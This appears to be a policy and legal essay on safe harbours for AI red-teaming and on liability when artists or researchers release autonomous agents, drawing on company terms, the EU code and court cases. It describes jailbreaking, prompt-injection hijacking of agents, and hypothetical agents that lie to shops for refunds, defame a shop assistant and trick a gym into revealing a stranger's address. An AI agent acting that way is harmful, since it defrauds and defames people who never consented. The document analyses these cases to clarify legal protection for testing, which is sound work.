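When Longpre and colleagues reviewed seven AI companies in early 2024, several already had safe harbours, but these mostly covered conventional security flaws such as unauthorised access to accounts. The companies still banned jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety rules. The researchers knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. One artist found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning. The researchers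 note that suspensions without refunds soon cost hundreds of dollars.

Under the proposed legal safe harbour, a company would authorise good-faith research into any flaw in its models, including behaviour that its usage policy forbids. It would waive the relevant terms, promise not to sue, and confirm the tester's good faith if somebody else sued. In return, testers would report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and stop testing if they came across other people's data.

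The technical safe harbour would require companies to make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. This is difficult because a researcher trying to jailbreak a model looks much like a criminal doing the same thing. Longpre and colleagues suggest two solutions. Universities or non-profit organisations could vouch for researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, or the company could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension and restore accounts it had wrongly closed.

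For agents on the open internet, letting testers appeal a ban is safer than making their accounts immune through advance approval, because closing the account may be the only way a developer can stop an agent that is attacking a stranger. The developer could close the account at once and restore it after checking what the tester was trying to do.

Longpre and colleagues' most important condition for the legal safe harbour was that companies should not have "sole discretion" to decide who acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then did. A company has an interest in doubting the motives of someone who has just embarrassed it. It may reasonably need to make a quick decision, but that decision doesn't have to be final. A court can decide whether the tester met the promise's conditions, unless the company has reserved discretion over that question. The tester may then have to show that the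 company used its discretion dishonestly or irrationally, which is much harder.

The proposal covers only civil liability, and it suits people who type prompts into a model better than people who release agents. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued that more testing adds no risk, since foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. That argument is fairly persuasive for a jailbreak that a researcher tries alone, but it fails for an agent that writes to strangers, because the test itself can harm them.

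### What companies have accepted since

OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. More than 350 researchers and advocates then signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour. In June 2024, Klyman and colleagues reported that multiple companies had said they would not change their policies until the government forced them to. A February 2025 brief from Stanford HAI still described no major developer as offering comprehensive protection, but it is not independent confirmation because it had the same lead authors and drew on their 2024 review.

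Regulators achieved more in Europe. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is voluntary and covers general-purpose AI models. Regulators will presume that a company following it complies with the AI Act, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls a strong incentive to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

Under the code, developers of the most advanced models must normally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their models, including the version with the fewest safeguards, which is similar to the models AISI ran in July. Developers may not take "any legal or technical retaliation" over the evaluators' testing or published findings, which covers both the legal and technical protections in the 2024 proposal. Evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, misuse confidential user data, create a significant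 risk to public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

These conditions don't depend on whether the developer thinks an evaluator acted in good faith. But each developer sets the criteria for choosing its evaluators, and a freelance artist is unlikely to meet them. An evaluator who lost an account despite the commitment would probably have to complain to the EU's AI Office, because the commitment is part of a regulatory scheme rather than a contract with evaluators.

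The code's conditions also do little to protect outsiders. An agent that pesters a volunteer programmer for a week would hardly count as a significant risk to public safety, so the evaluator could keep the developer's protection, and the programmer would have to pursue the evaluator separately.

### HackerOne's statement, clause by clause

HackerOne launched its statement on AI research on 20 January 2026, and its customers can adopt it voluntarily, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor to protect responsible AI* (2026). CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that the statement is partly meant to fill the gap that the Department of Justice's charging policy leaves for AI research. Companies that adopt the statement can display a banner on their HackerOne profile.

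HackerOne's definition of good faith follows the department's wording with several changes. It replaces "security flaw" with "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so tests for bias or deception qualify. It also drops the requirement that the work be "solely" for testing, which helps artists, who could test a model and make a work from the results. But the main use of the findings must still be to make the system, or the people who use it, safer. An exhibition that publicized a flaw before anyone told the developer probably wouldn't count.

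The testing must also follow a design that avoids "any harm to individuals or the public". Outsiders are members of the public, so this clause should rule out an agent with a hostile personality file and free access to email. HackerOne's examples of conduct that may break the rules include causing unnecessary damage, removing sensitive data, and copying a system to build a competing product.

The statement applies only to AI systems that the company owns or controls. A company that builds a customer service agent on a model rented from a developer might therefore be able to authorise tests of the agent but not of the model. A tester who wanted to attack both would be wise to get permission from both the company and the developer.

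The company waives its terms only "on a limited basis", where they would interfere with the research. It also promises not to sue testers who bypass technical protections. This covers the legal claims about digital locks that worried AI researchers in the 2024 copyright review.

HackerOne's statement does not explicitly promise to keep a tester's account open. Waiving the terms removes the usual reason for closing it, but an automated system can suspend an account before anyone considers whether the waiver applies. HackerOne also offers no way to appeal a suspension. It has therefore standardised most of the legal safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues wanted, but little of the technical one.

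When someone else sues a tester, the company's promise to vouch for their good faith doesn't include paying for a lawyer or covering damages.

### Terms at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting around a model's safeguards | Forbidden, with case-by-case exceptions | Outside the safe harbour, though Anthropic welcomes reports | Forbidden, though Google may make exceptions |
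| Tests of agents | A public bounty covers some harmful behaviour | A bounty covers flaws in code, not model behaviour | No separate rule in the AI use policy |
| Who decides | OpenAI, with an appeal to the company | Anthropic, in its "sole determination" | Google |
| Other people's systems | Users may not compromise them | The safe harbour does not cover them | Users may not disrupt them |

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid circumventing safeguards and "unsolicited safety testing". The company does not define the quoted phrase, which also appeared in its *Usage policies* (2025) and, read broadly, could cover almost any independent red-teaming. The current policies permit research and model evaluation in their rules on training other models, but that permission applies only to those rules. OpenAI can approve otherwise forbidden uses for a particular partner,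 sometimes under written terms.

A bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws, presumably counts as soliciting the tests it invites. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened one for safety problems, including harmful actions by its own agents. One category covers attacks in which an outsider's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak information or do something harmful. The attack must work at least half the time, so testers have to repeat it, which is easier and much safer with invented victims and accounts that the testers control.

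For other harmful actions by an agent, a report must show "plausible and material harm". A tester could do this by showing what an agent would have sent, without letting the message reach anyone. Testers who examine connections between models and outside tools must follow the terms of any third parties involved. OpenAI excludes ordinary jailbreaks but sometimes runs private bounties for them. It says testers in its biology programme must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. That rules out artists who want to show the results, though a paid red-teamer may accept it.

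Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) promises no legal action against good-faith security researchers but excludes red-teaming of the company's models. Anthropic asks people to report jailbreaks by email instead, but that request does not include a promise to take no action against their accounts. The company has also paid for some model testing. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a jailbreak that worked across many topics on an unreleased system.

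In May 2026, more than two years after the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, Anthropic still reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether testers in its bounty programme had acted in good faith. The programme runs on HackerOne but used Anthropic's own safe harbour wording. Anthropic generally presumes good faith if testers follow its rules, but one rule in the 2025 policy requires them to comply with all applicable laws at all times. An operator whose agent broke into someone else's server while looking for a flaw in Anthropic's systems could therefore lose Anthropic's protection and also face a claim from the server's owner.

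Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the only one of these policies to mention art. Google prohibits manipulating its models into breaking its rules, but it may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefits substantially outweigh the harm. The policy provides no way to get an exception in advance. An artist could cite the exceptions to contest a ban, but this protects them much less than a promise made before the work begins.

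OpenAI offers red-teamers who study agents the clearest route to protection, provided that the test fits its bounty programme. None of the three companies' published rules offers everyone both of the promises in the 2024 proposal, not to sue and not to ban. The EU code gives selected evaluators better protection.

### What a developer cannot forgive

Suppose an artist tells an agent to see how many free coffee machines it can get by complaining to shops. The agent writes to a small shop, falsely claims that a machine it bought there caught fire, and receives a refund. When a shop assistant questions the next claim, the agent posts a review accusing her by name of stealing from customers.

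The developer decides that this was good-faith research. It forgives the artist for breaking its rule against deceit, keeps the account open, and promises not to sue. The shop can still demand its money back for misrepresentation, the review site can ban the artist, and the assistant can sue for defamation. None of them agreed to the developer's promise, and the developer can't waive other people's claims.

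The developer also can't authorise the agent to enter the shop's computers. Authorisation has to come from someone with authority over the system, so a clause that makes an attack on the developer's own website lawful doesn't cover the same attack on the shop's. If the developer had built an imitation shop for the test, it could have authorised the whole test.

A letter from the developer confirming that the artist acted in good faith might help the artist against an accusation of fraud, because fraud requires dishonesty. It would help less with the review, which harms the assistant's reputation just as much if the artist meant well. The letter could even support the assistant's case that the artist was careless, by confirming that the purpose of the experiment was to see how badly the agent would behave.

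Longpre and colleagues describe their proposal as "indemnifying" safety research. That would normally mean paying for claims against the researcher, but the commitments they list don't include this. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's terms instead seek to indemnify the company broadly against bad outcomes from the use of its products. If the shop sued a developer with terms like these, the developer might try to recover its costs from the artist, and a waiver of terms that restrict research wouldn't obviously prevent that.

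A promise between a developer and a tester gives outsiders no compensation if a test harms them. The developer could choose to pay them, up to a fixed amount, for harm done in tests it had approved. It would then have a good reason to examine the plans carefully.

### Running an agent on a commercial model

An artist or red-teamer should first check whether the planned behaviour breaks the developer's ordinary rules, even if no one intends to attack the model. OpenAI, for example, forbids deceit, spam and impersonation. An agent that invents a customer to get a refund breaks those rules whether or not it bypasses a filter. Written permission that describes the agent's tools and the people it may contact is more useful than a general statement about good faith.

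Some operators will avoid account bans by running a model with published weights on their own computers. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers favoured Meta's Llama models partly for this reason. These operators still owe outsiders the same duties, but there is no longer a developer who might notice an attack and stop it. Running the model themselves can therefore make a public experiment more dangerous while making them feel more secure.

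A company's promise protects a tester much more if the agent stays on systems that the company or the tester controls. The artist could set up an imitation shop, pay volunteers to answer the complaints, and have the agent lie to them and write its review on a private page. The developer's permission would then cover breaches of its own terms, and the volunteers' consent would cover most of the rest. But the artist would lose the reactions of people who believed the story, which may have been the point of the work.

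### A promise from every platform

In principle, every forum, shop and mail host could make a similar promise. The disclose.io clause is free to copy, and HackerOne's earlier safe harbour for conventional security research has been popular with companies. But the existing statements cover people looking for flaws in the company's own systems, whereas a forum would have to agree to let an unsupervised agent operate among its members so that someone else can study the agent.

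Most forums would have little reason to make this promise. A developer that authorises testing gets reports about its own product, while a forum might get extra work for its moderators. Even if four out of five websites made the promise, an agent that picked ten at random would have only about an 11% chance of landing only on sites that had done so. The operator often couldn't check the sites in advance, because the agent chooses where to go.

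Software could solve that part of the problem. Willing sites could publish a standard notice that they accept test agents, and the operator could block the agent from every other address. This seems feasible for a few dozen sites, particularly if experimenters paid them and shared the results. It would be better than releasing an agent without the sites' consent.

A promise not to sue can cover websites more easily than people. A forum's owner can waive the forum's claims, but not a member's right to sue over a false accusation. Asking members directly would be better than burying consent to test agents in the forum's terms. The owner also can't waive the claims of people who never visit the forum, and an agent can write about anyone. Covering everyone an agent might affect would require consent from people the operator can't identify in advance.

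## Artistic freedom and public-interest defences

Some artists and journalists argue that they don't need everyone's consent, because the law protects free expression and the public gains from what they reveal. Courts and prosecutors have occasionally had to decide whether such arguments excuse a crime. In the best-known case involving a machine, a shopping bot bought drugs for a Swiss art gallery.

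### The Random Darknet Shopper

Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo, who work as the art group !Mediengruppe Bitnik, programmed a bot in 2014. Each week it had $100 in bitcoin to spend on Agora, a market on the darknet, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities. It bought a random item and had the seller post it to the Kunst Halle St. Gallen, which displayed whatever arrived. The bot bought 12 items between October 2014 and January 2015, according to EPFL's *Random Darknet Shopper*.

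The purchases included counterfeit jeans, a baseball cap with a hidden camera, a scan of a Hungarian passport and a set of fire brigade master keys, according to the security company Sophos. The Daily Dot's *Drug-buying robot arrested in Switzerland* (2015) reported that the sixth order was ten ecstasy pills from Germany for $48. CoinDesk's *Here's How a Dark Market Bot Sent Ecstasy to an Art Gallery* (2014) reported that they arrived in early November, vacuum-sealed inside a DVD case.

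The bot was far simpler than a modern agent and couldn't change its plans or argue with anyone, but it completed purchases without human approval. In Exposing the Invisible's *Anonymity*, Smoljo said the group wanted to make "a piece of art which is out of our control".

Although random selection made each purchase unpredictable, drugs were not an unlikely result. Even if only one listing in ten had been for drugs, 12 random purchases would have had a 72% chance of including at least one. A legal comment in The Mary Sue's *Welp, Computers are Ordering Illegal Drugs From the Internet Now* argued that leaving the bot on the darknet until it found contraband was hard to distinguish from intent. That argument is strongest for the second half of the run, because the artists let the bot keep shopping after the pills arrived.

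According to Sophos, the artists told the Guardian that they owned the drugs and were "responsible for everything the bot does", but believed that the Swiss constitution protected art in the public interest. Weisskopf also told Vice that they had "never possessed the drugs", since possession usually means that police find them in somebody's pockets. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and a court might have asked the artists to choose between them.

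On 12 January 2015, the day after the exhibition closed, the St. Gallen public prosecutor's office seized the whole work, saying it wanted to destroy the drugs so they could not endanger anyone. By then the pills had been on public display for about two months. In April, the prosecutor dropped the case and returned everything except the pills, which the authorities had tested and destroyed, according to the artists' statement in Gorton (2015), *Police release MDMA-buying online art bot without charge*.

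According to the artists' summary of the prosecutor's order, quoted in The Independent's *Art robot that buys MDMA released by authorities*, the prosecutor considered possession of the ecstasy a "reasonable means" of starting a public debate about the exhibition's questions. The prosecutor accepted that the risk to third parties was small and found that the interest in those questions outweighed it. Thomas Hansjakob, whom The Washington Times (2015) named as the authorities' spokesman, gave CNBC more practical reasons: the pills were safe where they were, nobody could take them, and the artists never meant to sell or consume them.

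### Why one prosecutor's decision sets no rule

A prosecutor's decision to drop a case covers only the suspects and acts involved. In Switzerland, a final order dropping a case counts as an acquittal, according to Jesus.ch's *Strafverfahren gegen christliche Schule und Gemeinde eingestellt*, a report on an unrelated St. Gallen case. The order therefore protected Weisskopf and Smoljo over those ten pills, but it did not bind prosecutors in Zurich or abroad. The artists ran the bot again in London that December, according to Kunsthaus Zurich's *Refuse to be Human* (2021), and the Swiss order would have been no defence to a British drugs charge.

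The decision also meant that no judge considered who is liable when a bot breaks the law by itself, which was the artists' main question. Weisskopf told Vice that going to court might have been "really interesting", though she added that their job was to produce art.

Anyone who relies on the case should look at what happened to three Swedish journalists who relied on similar decisions.

### The gun in Malmö

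After a series of shootings in Malmö in 2010, the editor-in-chief of the tabloid Expressen decided to find out how easily someone could buy an illegal gun there. He and a news editor planned for a reporter, Diamant Salihu, to buy a firearm without ammunition and hand it to the police as soon as possible. The paper would report the outcome whatever it was. The European Court of Human Rights' *Salihu and Others v. Sweden* (2016) describes what happened next.

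Salihu bought a gun on 24 October while a photographer watched and the news editor listened by phone for safety. Salihu and the photographer drove about 25 minutes to their hotel, called the police, and locked the gun in a security box. Officers collected it half an hour later. The newspaper published the story the next day.

Under Swedish law, someone who voluntarily hands in a gun can be prosecuted only if the public interest calls for it. A senior prosecutor decided that it did, partly because the law was unclear and a trial would clarify it. The St. Gallen prosecutor had reached the opposite decision in an equally novel case.

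The journalists argued that they had thought the purchase was legal because other journalists had handled firearms without being prosecuted. The trial court held that none of those cases was a precedent, since some predated the current weapons law and the others did not involve buying a gun. The editor had also called the gun "illegal" while planning the purchase.

All three Swedish courts that heard the case upheld the charges. The Court of Appeal thought the journalists had achieved their purpose when Salihu received an offer to buy the gun, so they did not need to buy it. In March 2015, the Supreme Court removed the trial court's suspended sentences but raised the fines to a total of about €18,500.

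### How a court balances expression against other interests

The journalists then complained to the European Court of Human Rights under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. A court applying Article 10 first asks whether the state interfered with expression. If it did, the interference must have a basis in law and pursue a legitimate aim, such as public safety or protecting other people's rights. It must also be "necessary in a democratic society", meaning that it meets a pressing social need and is proportionate to its aim. Most disputes are about this last condition.

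The Strasbourg court accepted that the convictions interfered with the journalists' expression, even though Sweden had punished them for the gun, not the article. The weapons law was clear and protected public safety. The subject was of public interest, but the court agreed with the Swedish judges that the newspaper could have illustrated the problem in other ways. It also took into account that the fines were modest and based on income, and that the Swedish courts had considered the free-speech argument carefully. In May 2016, it unanimously rejected the complaint as "manifestly ill-founded", without a full hearing of the merits.

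The judges said that breaking the law is highly relevant to whether a journalist has acted responsibly, but not decisive. A crime committed for journalism could therefore go unpunished in another case, as Sweden's Supreme Court also acknowledged. The Strasbourg court also leaves national authorities some room to decide how to balance the competing interests. It could well have accepted a small fine for the Swiss artists too, so the leniency in St. Gallen and the convictions in Malmö can both be compatible with Article 10.

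Reporters Without Borders had condemned the first convictions in a statement archived by UNHCR: "If reporters cannot investigate sensitive subjects, then investigative reporting does not exist." This overstates the effect of the ruling, because Salihu could legally have collected offers and published them. But an offer to sell a gun is weaker evidence than the gun itself, because some sellers are bluffing or planning a robbery. If a newspaper printed only offers, critics could say that nobody would have delivered.

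*Case Law, Strasbourg, Salihu v Sweden* (Voorhoof and Simons, 2016) calls this kind of reporting "check it out" journalism. The European Court of Human Rights considered another example a few months before the Salihu decision, in *Erdtmann v. Germany* (2016). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a television reporter carried a hidden butterfly knife through security at four German airports and onto four planes. German courts convicted him, and the European Court rejected his complaint.

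Erdtmann was in effect an uninvited red-teamer. According to the full decision on Lexploria, he had taped the knife, and security staff later used his film for training. A test can therefore lead to a conviction even if it proves useful to the people it tested. By the reasoning in Salihu, he had already shown the flaw once he passed the checkpoint, and boarding the planes added danger but little evidence.

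Artists have the same protection under Article 10 as journalists, and so do galleries that show their work. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Artistic expression*, this protection covers work that offends, shocks or disturbs, but it also carries duties and responsibilities. In *Karttunen v. Finland* (2011), an artist had exhibited illegal images of children that she had found online. She wanted to start a debate about how easily people could get such images, but this did not lessen the harm to the children shown. The Finnish courts convicted her without imposing a penalty, and the European Court found no violation of Article 10.

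### General laws in the United States

American courts do less balancing of this kind. The leading case is Cohen v. Cowles Media (1991). Dan Cohen, who worked on a Republican campaign in Minnesota, gave reporters court records about a rival candidate after they promised not to name him. Two newspapers named him anyway, and he lost his job. The US Supreme Court held, five to four, that the First Amendment did not prevent him from suing over the broken promise. It said the press must obey laws that apply to everyone, such as the law against breaking into an office, even if this incidentally makes reporting harder. Cohen eventually kept an award of $200,000.

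The same principle applies to artists and protesters. In United States v. O'Brien (1968), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card to persuade others to oppose the war. It reasoned that the government had a substantial interest in keeping the draft system working, unrelated to suppressing his message. An artist whose agent defrauds a shop would have great difficulty arguing that the purpose of fraud law is to suppress art.

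However, an outsider who wins a lawsuit in an American court may recover almost nothing. In the 1990s, two reporters for the broadcaster ABC used false CVs to get jobs at the supermarket chain Food Lion and secretly filmed how it handled meat. A jury awarded the company more than $5.5 million, mostly to punish ABC. After the appeal, only $2 remained, one dollar for trespass and one for the reporters' disloyalty as employees. The appeals court would not let Food Lion recover for damage from the broadcast without meeting the much stricter rules for defamation. An experimenter whose agent gets inside an organisation under a false name might also lose the case but pay very little.

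### Goldfish in blenders and a bot's death threat

The Danish case of "Helena" shows how much can depend on whether anyone suffered. In 2000, the artist Marco Evaristti put live goldfish in ten blenders at the Trapholt museum, and visitors could press the buttons. Two fish died. After an animal protection group complained, police fined the museum's director, Peter Meyer, 2,000 kroner for ignoring an order to cut the power. He refused to pay, telling the court that artists have the right to challenge ideas of right and wrong, according to the Mail & Guardian's *The fine art of liquidised fish* (2003).

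The court acquitted Meyer after a vet and a technician testified that the fish had died without suffering. The Week's *Art vs. fish* reports that the judge said they had been killed "instantly" and "humanely". Meyer had argued for artistic freedom, but the reported reasons concern how quickly the blenders killed the fish. The ruling therefore offers little support to an artist whose work causes slow deaths.

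The case also raises the question of who did the harm. Evaristti designed the work and visitors pressed the buttons, but only the director, who had kept the power on after being told to cut it, went to court. An agent's operator is often in the director's position, because the operator decides whether to keep the agent running when a stranger may provoke it into doing something harmful.

A Dutch case from February 2015 involved authorship more directly. The software developer Jeffry van der Goot ran a Twitter bot that tried to make new sentences from random pieces of his old tweets. A technology student known as Wxcafe had written the program, according to Tech Monitor. The bot posted "I seriously want to kill people" about an upcoming event in Amsterdam. According to Sophos' *Robot tweets “I seriously want to kill people”, prompts police response*, police visited van der Goot, and he shut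 the bot down. He said the post had been a reply to another bot.

The police went to van der Goot, who ran the bot, although somebody else had written it and the sentence was generated at random. That was a sensible place to start, because he could stop the bot, but it doesn't mean he was guilty of making a threat. Dutch courts can treat a person as intending a result if they knowingly accepted a considerable chance of it, and van der Goot could hardly have expected that sentence. His position would have been weaker if he had restarted the bot unchanged and it had made a second threat.

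The threat would have been just as frightening to people planning to attend the event if a person had typed it. Police have to respond to such a message before they know who or what wrote it, so even an innocent accident wastes their time.

### A written defence in British data protection law

Under Article 10, courts strike a general balance, but a statutory defence can be more specific. Section 170 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, as published by Better Regulation, makes it an offence to obtain or disclose personal data "knowingly or recklessly" without the consent of the organisation responsible for it. *Part 6 Enforcement* (2018), which contains the section, provides two public-interest defences.

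One defence applies if obtaining or disclosing the data was in fact justified in the public interest. The other covers people who acted for one of the "special purposes", which the *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018) defines as journalism and academic, artistic or literary purposes. They must have intended the material to be published and reasonably believed that their conduct was justified in the public interest. This second defence can protect a person who was wrong about the public interest, if the mistake was reasonable.

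Neither defence requires formal credentials in journalism or art. The blog Information Rights and Wrongs describes a mother who received a report that the police later said they had released by mistake. The police demanded that she destroy it and referred her apparent refusal to the data protection regulator as a possible offence. The blog points out that the journalism defence could apply to her.

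The accused has to prove these defences, though usually only to the civil standard of more likely than not, so the accused loses if the evidence on the public interest is evenly balanced. Under Article 10, by contrast, the state must convincingly justify its interference. Courts sometimes use human rights law to lighten the burden on the accused, but an experimenter would be unwise to rely on this.

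Suppose an artist wants to show how carelessly gyms protect their members' privacy. The artist's agent emails a gym, pretends to be a member who has forgotten which address is on file, and receives a stranger's home address. If the artist told the agent to do this, the offence is fairly clear. To use the defence, the artist would need evidence of a planned work and a good reason for believing that the public interest justified taking this person's address. A judge would probably ask why the artist didn't have the agent request the address of a volunteer who belonged to the gym, which would have tested the gym just as well.

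The defence is harder to apply if the artist only told the agent to "investigate gyms". An artist who never foresaw the trick was neither knowing nor reckless and doesn't need a defence. One who foresaw it and let the agent run was probably reckless, and must then show a reasonable belief that obtaining the data was justified "in the particular circumstances". But the artist may have been asleep at the time and known nothing about those circumstances, with at best a general belief that the project was worthwhile. Keeping the address after reading the log can be a separate offence, though by then the artist knows enough to form a belief about whether keeping it is justified.

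English defamation law has a similar defence for statements on matters of public interest, with the same weakness. An operator relying on it must have reasonably believed that publishing the statement was in the public interest, which is hard to show for a post they never read.

The regulator's guidance on a related exemption, the ICO's *Apply the journalism exemption*, requires journalists to be able to demonstrate a reasonable belief in the public interest. A dated note written before the run, explaining why the project needs real people's data and what the agent may collect, would be much better evidence than an explanation given after a complaint.

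A related offence covers working out the identities behind anonymised data. *Offences relating to personal data* (2018) includes the same defence for artists and journalists, plus one for people who test whether the anonymisation works. These testers must not intend to cause damage or distress, and must notify the regulator or the organisation responsible, within 72 hours where feasible. Parliament made the artists' defence depend instead on their purpose and what they reasonably believed. It makes sense to require only testers to report, because people whose data is exposed don't benefit if a tester keeps the flaw secret, and artists normally make their work public anyway.

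Each set of defences applies only to its own offences. If the agent had guessed a password to get the address, the artist could also face a charge under the Computer Misuse Act, and the British government's proposed security defence would not cover the artist.

### Necessity, precautions and the people at risk

For comparison, a Swedish court in December 2025 acquitted six climate activists over a protest in which two women smeared red paint on a Monet at Stockholm's National Museum. They had chosen a painting behind protective glass and used paint that was easy to remove, according to SpaceDaily. The court found that they had not intended lasting damage and ordered no compensation. The museum was left with repair costs of nearly €15,000, according to The European Conservative's *Monet Attackers Walk Free*.

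| Case | Who or what was at risk | Precautions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Darknet Shopper | Gallery visitors, slightly | Pills secured in the display | Prosecutor dropped the case |
| Gun in Malmö | The public, briefly | No ammunition; prompt call to the police | Convictions and fines |
| Knife on four flights | Passengers | Blade taped | Conviction |
| "Helena" | Goldfish | Power left on despite an order | Acquittal |
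| Paint on a Monet | The painting and its frame | Protective glass; removable paint | Acquittal |

The seriousness of the offence clearly affected these results, since precautions alone don't explain them. The Swedish journalists were much more careful than the Danish museum, but they were convicted and the museum's director wasn't. The journalists' offence involved an illegal gun, which legislators treat as dangerous whoever holds it.

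The journalists' precautions and purpose reduced their punishment from the normal prison sentence to fines. A good purpose seems to work better as a reason for leniency than as a defence, so it may get an experimenter a lighter sentence but doesn't remove the conviction. Precautions help more when the offence requires intent to cause damage, as they did for the climate activists, because they are evidence of what a person intended.

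Necessity is harder to judge, because experimenters choose their own questions. If the Swiss artists wanted to show that a bot could find drugs for sale, they could have stopped it before it paid. But they also wanted to study trust between anonymous buyers and sellers, which required the goods to arrive. According to Sophos, the artists told the Guardian that there had been no scams and that a seller who couldn't deliver a handbag had refunded the money. Almost any risky act becomes necessary if the question is narrow enough, so a court also has to consider whether the question is important enough to justify the risk, as the Swedish Supreme Court did when it weighed the journalistic value of completing the purchase.

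Stopping at the offer would often be enough for an experiment with an agent. A reporter can consider an offer and walk away, but an agent can accept within seconds, so the operator has to build in a pause. For example, the agent could choose goods and fill a basket while a person controlled the payment. This would show nearly everything about what the agent would buy, though not whether the seller would have delivered.

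In most of these cases the danger was to the public in general or to property, and the Strasbourg court noted in Salihu that the interests on both sides were public. An agent that publishes a false accusation harms a particular person, whose reputation and private life are protected by Article 8 of the Convention. In principle, courts give Article 8 rights and freedom of expression equal respect. The Expressen journalists harmed nobody and still lost, so the operator of such an agent would probably have a harder case than they did.

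### Protecting provocation without protecting every release

The best argument for protecting provocative art is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which works will matter. The Random Darknet Shopper raised the question of who is responsible for software that buys things by itself, about a decade before such software became an ordinary product. Weisskopf said in the Exposing the Invisible interview that the group's bots playfully raise the same questions as trading bots and self-driving cars. Companies selling agents have little reason to show their products' worst behaviour in public, and a researcher might have dismissed the ten pills the bot bought as a single anecdote. The display made people argue about who is responsible. It cost at most $100 a week and posed a small risk to visitors.

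Judges also have good reason not to decide whether a work is any good. The Swedish trial court remarked that the journalists appeared to be taking planned risks "to create sensational news". The journalists replied on appeal that courts should not evaluate the quality of an article. They were right, but the remark was also unnecessary, because their purchase would have been just as illegal if the article had not been sensational.

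This argument supports wide freedom in what artists show and say, but gives much less support to making strangers bear the risk. Smoljo said the group wants to expose systems and never people. The Shopper mostly kept to that aim, although the $48 went to a drug dealer. An agent that humiliates a volunteer departs further from it.

The main objection is that anyone can call a release art, as easily as MJ Rathbun's operator called his a "social experiment". This is a decisive objection to exempting everyone with an artistic purpose, but a weak one to the balancing that European courts already do. The judges in Salihu accepted that the journalists had a genuine journalistic purpose and still upheld their convictions because of what they did. Falsely claiming to be an artist would therefore gain a defendant little, since even a true claim may fail. As with security research, courts can also check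 some of the facts behind the claim. For example, Expressen had agreed before the purchase to publish the result, whatever it was, and to give the gun to the police, and it did both within about a day.

Under this approach, people can wait years to learn whether they acted lawfully. More than four years passed between the purchase in Malmö and the Supreme Court's ruling, and the European Court of Human Rights took another fourteen months. Expressen's staff had the backing of an established newspaper, but a freelance artist with an equally good case might have to plead guilty because they couldn't afford a long legal fight.

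## Ethics review of experiments on people who have not consented

An ethics review board judges an experiment before it begins rather than after the harm is done, as a court does, sometimes years later. A board can also approve a study whose subjects don't know they are in one. How well it could protect outsiders from an agent depends on what its rules let it consider and on whether researchers have to follow its decisions. Two experiments on online communities exposed problems with both. In one, researchers used AI to argue with Reddit users under invented identities. In the other, researchers sent flawed code to the people who maintain the Linux operating system.

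### Review under the Common Rule

American boards apply the Common Rule, which 15 federal bodies adopted in 1991 and others have adopted since, according to J. J. Keller's *§ 26.1102 Definitions*. The health department's version, 45 CFR 46, is in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2018).

Suppose a university team with a federal grant wants to know whether an agent will lie to finish a task. The team tells the agent to find speakers for a conference that doesn't exist, and the agent emails 200 experts.

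The board first has to decide whether a project is research. *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. The conference study meets that definition, but a one-off artwork usually doesn't. The rule also excludes journalism and similar work that focuses on the particular people it describes.

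The board then asks whether the research has human subjects. UT Tyler's *Key Definitions* defines a human subject as a living person about whom an investigator obtains information by intervening or interacting with them, or by using their identifiable private information. An email is an interaction, and presumably still is when an agent writes it, as it would be if a research assistant did. Lehigh University's *IRB Frequently Asked Questions* says that collecting data by interacting with people is human subjects research even if the data isn't private. But the definition covers only people "about whom" information is obtained, so the team could argue that it is studying the agent and not the experts.

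Some low-risk research on people is exempt from most of the rule, including many surveys and brief, harmless interventions with adults who agree in advance. An intervention that deceives people can be exempt only if they agreed beforehand to be misled, a condition also included in Saint Mary-of-the-Woods College's guidance. The 200 experts haven't agreed to take part or to be misled, so the team can't use the exemption for interventions.

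If no exemption applies, the board weighs the risks. The team must keep them as low as it reasonably can, and the remaining risks must be reasonable given the benefits to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge the experiment is expected to produce. A board might tell this team to withdraw each invitation within an hour, before anyone books a train, or to recruit experts who have agreed to receive some false invitations over the next year.

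Finally, the team must get the subjects' informed consent or persuade the board to waive it. A waiver is possible only if:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
- the team could not practicably do it without the waiver;
- any identifiable private information it uses is necessary in that form;
- the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights or welfare; and
- the subjects learn about the study afterwards, where appropriate.

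Minimal risk means harm or discomfort no more likely or serious than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or routine examinations. The conference study might meet this standard, since academics get dubious invitations every week. But the standard loosens as more agents pester people, because being pestered becomes a more ordinary part of life and an experiment that adds to it then looks less risky.

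### Whom the rule does not bind

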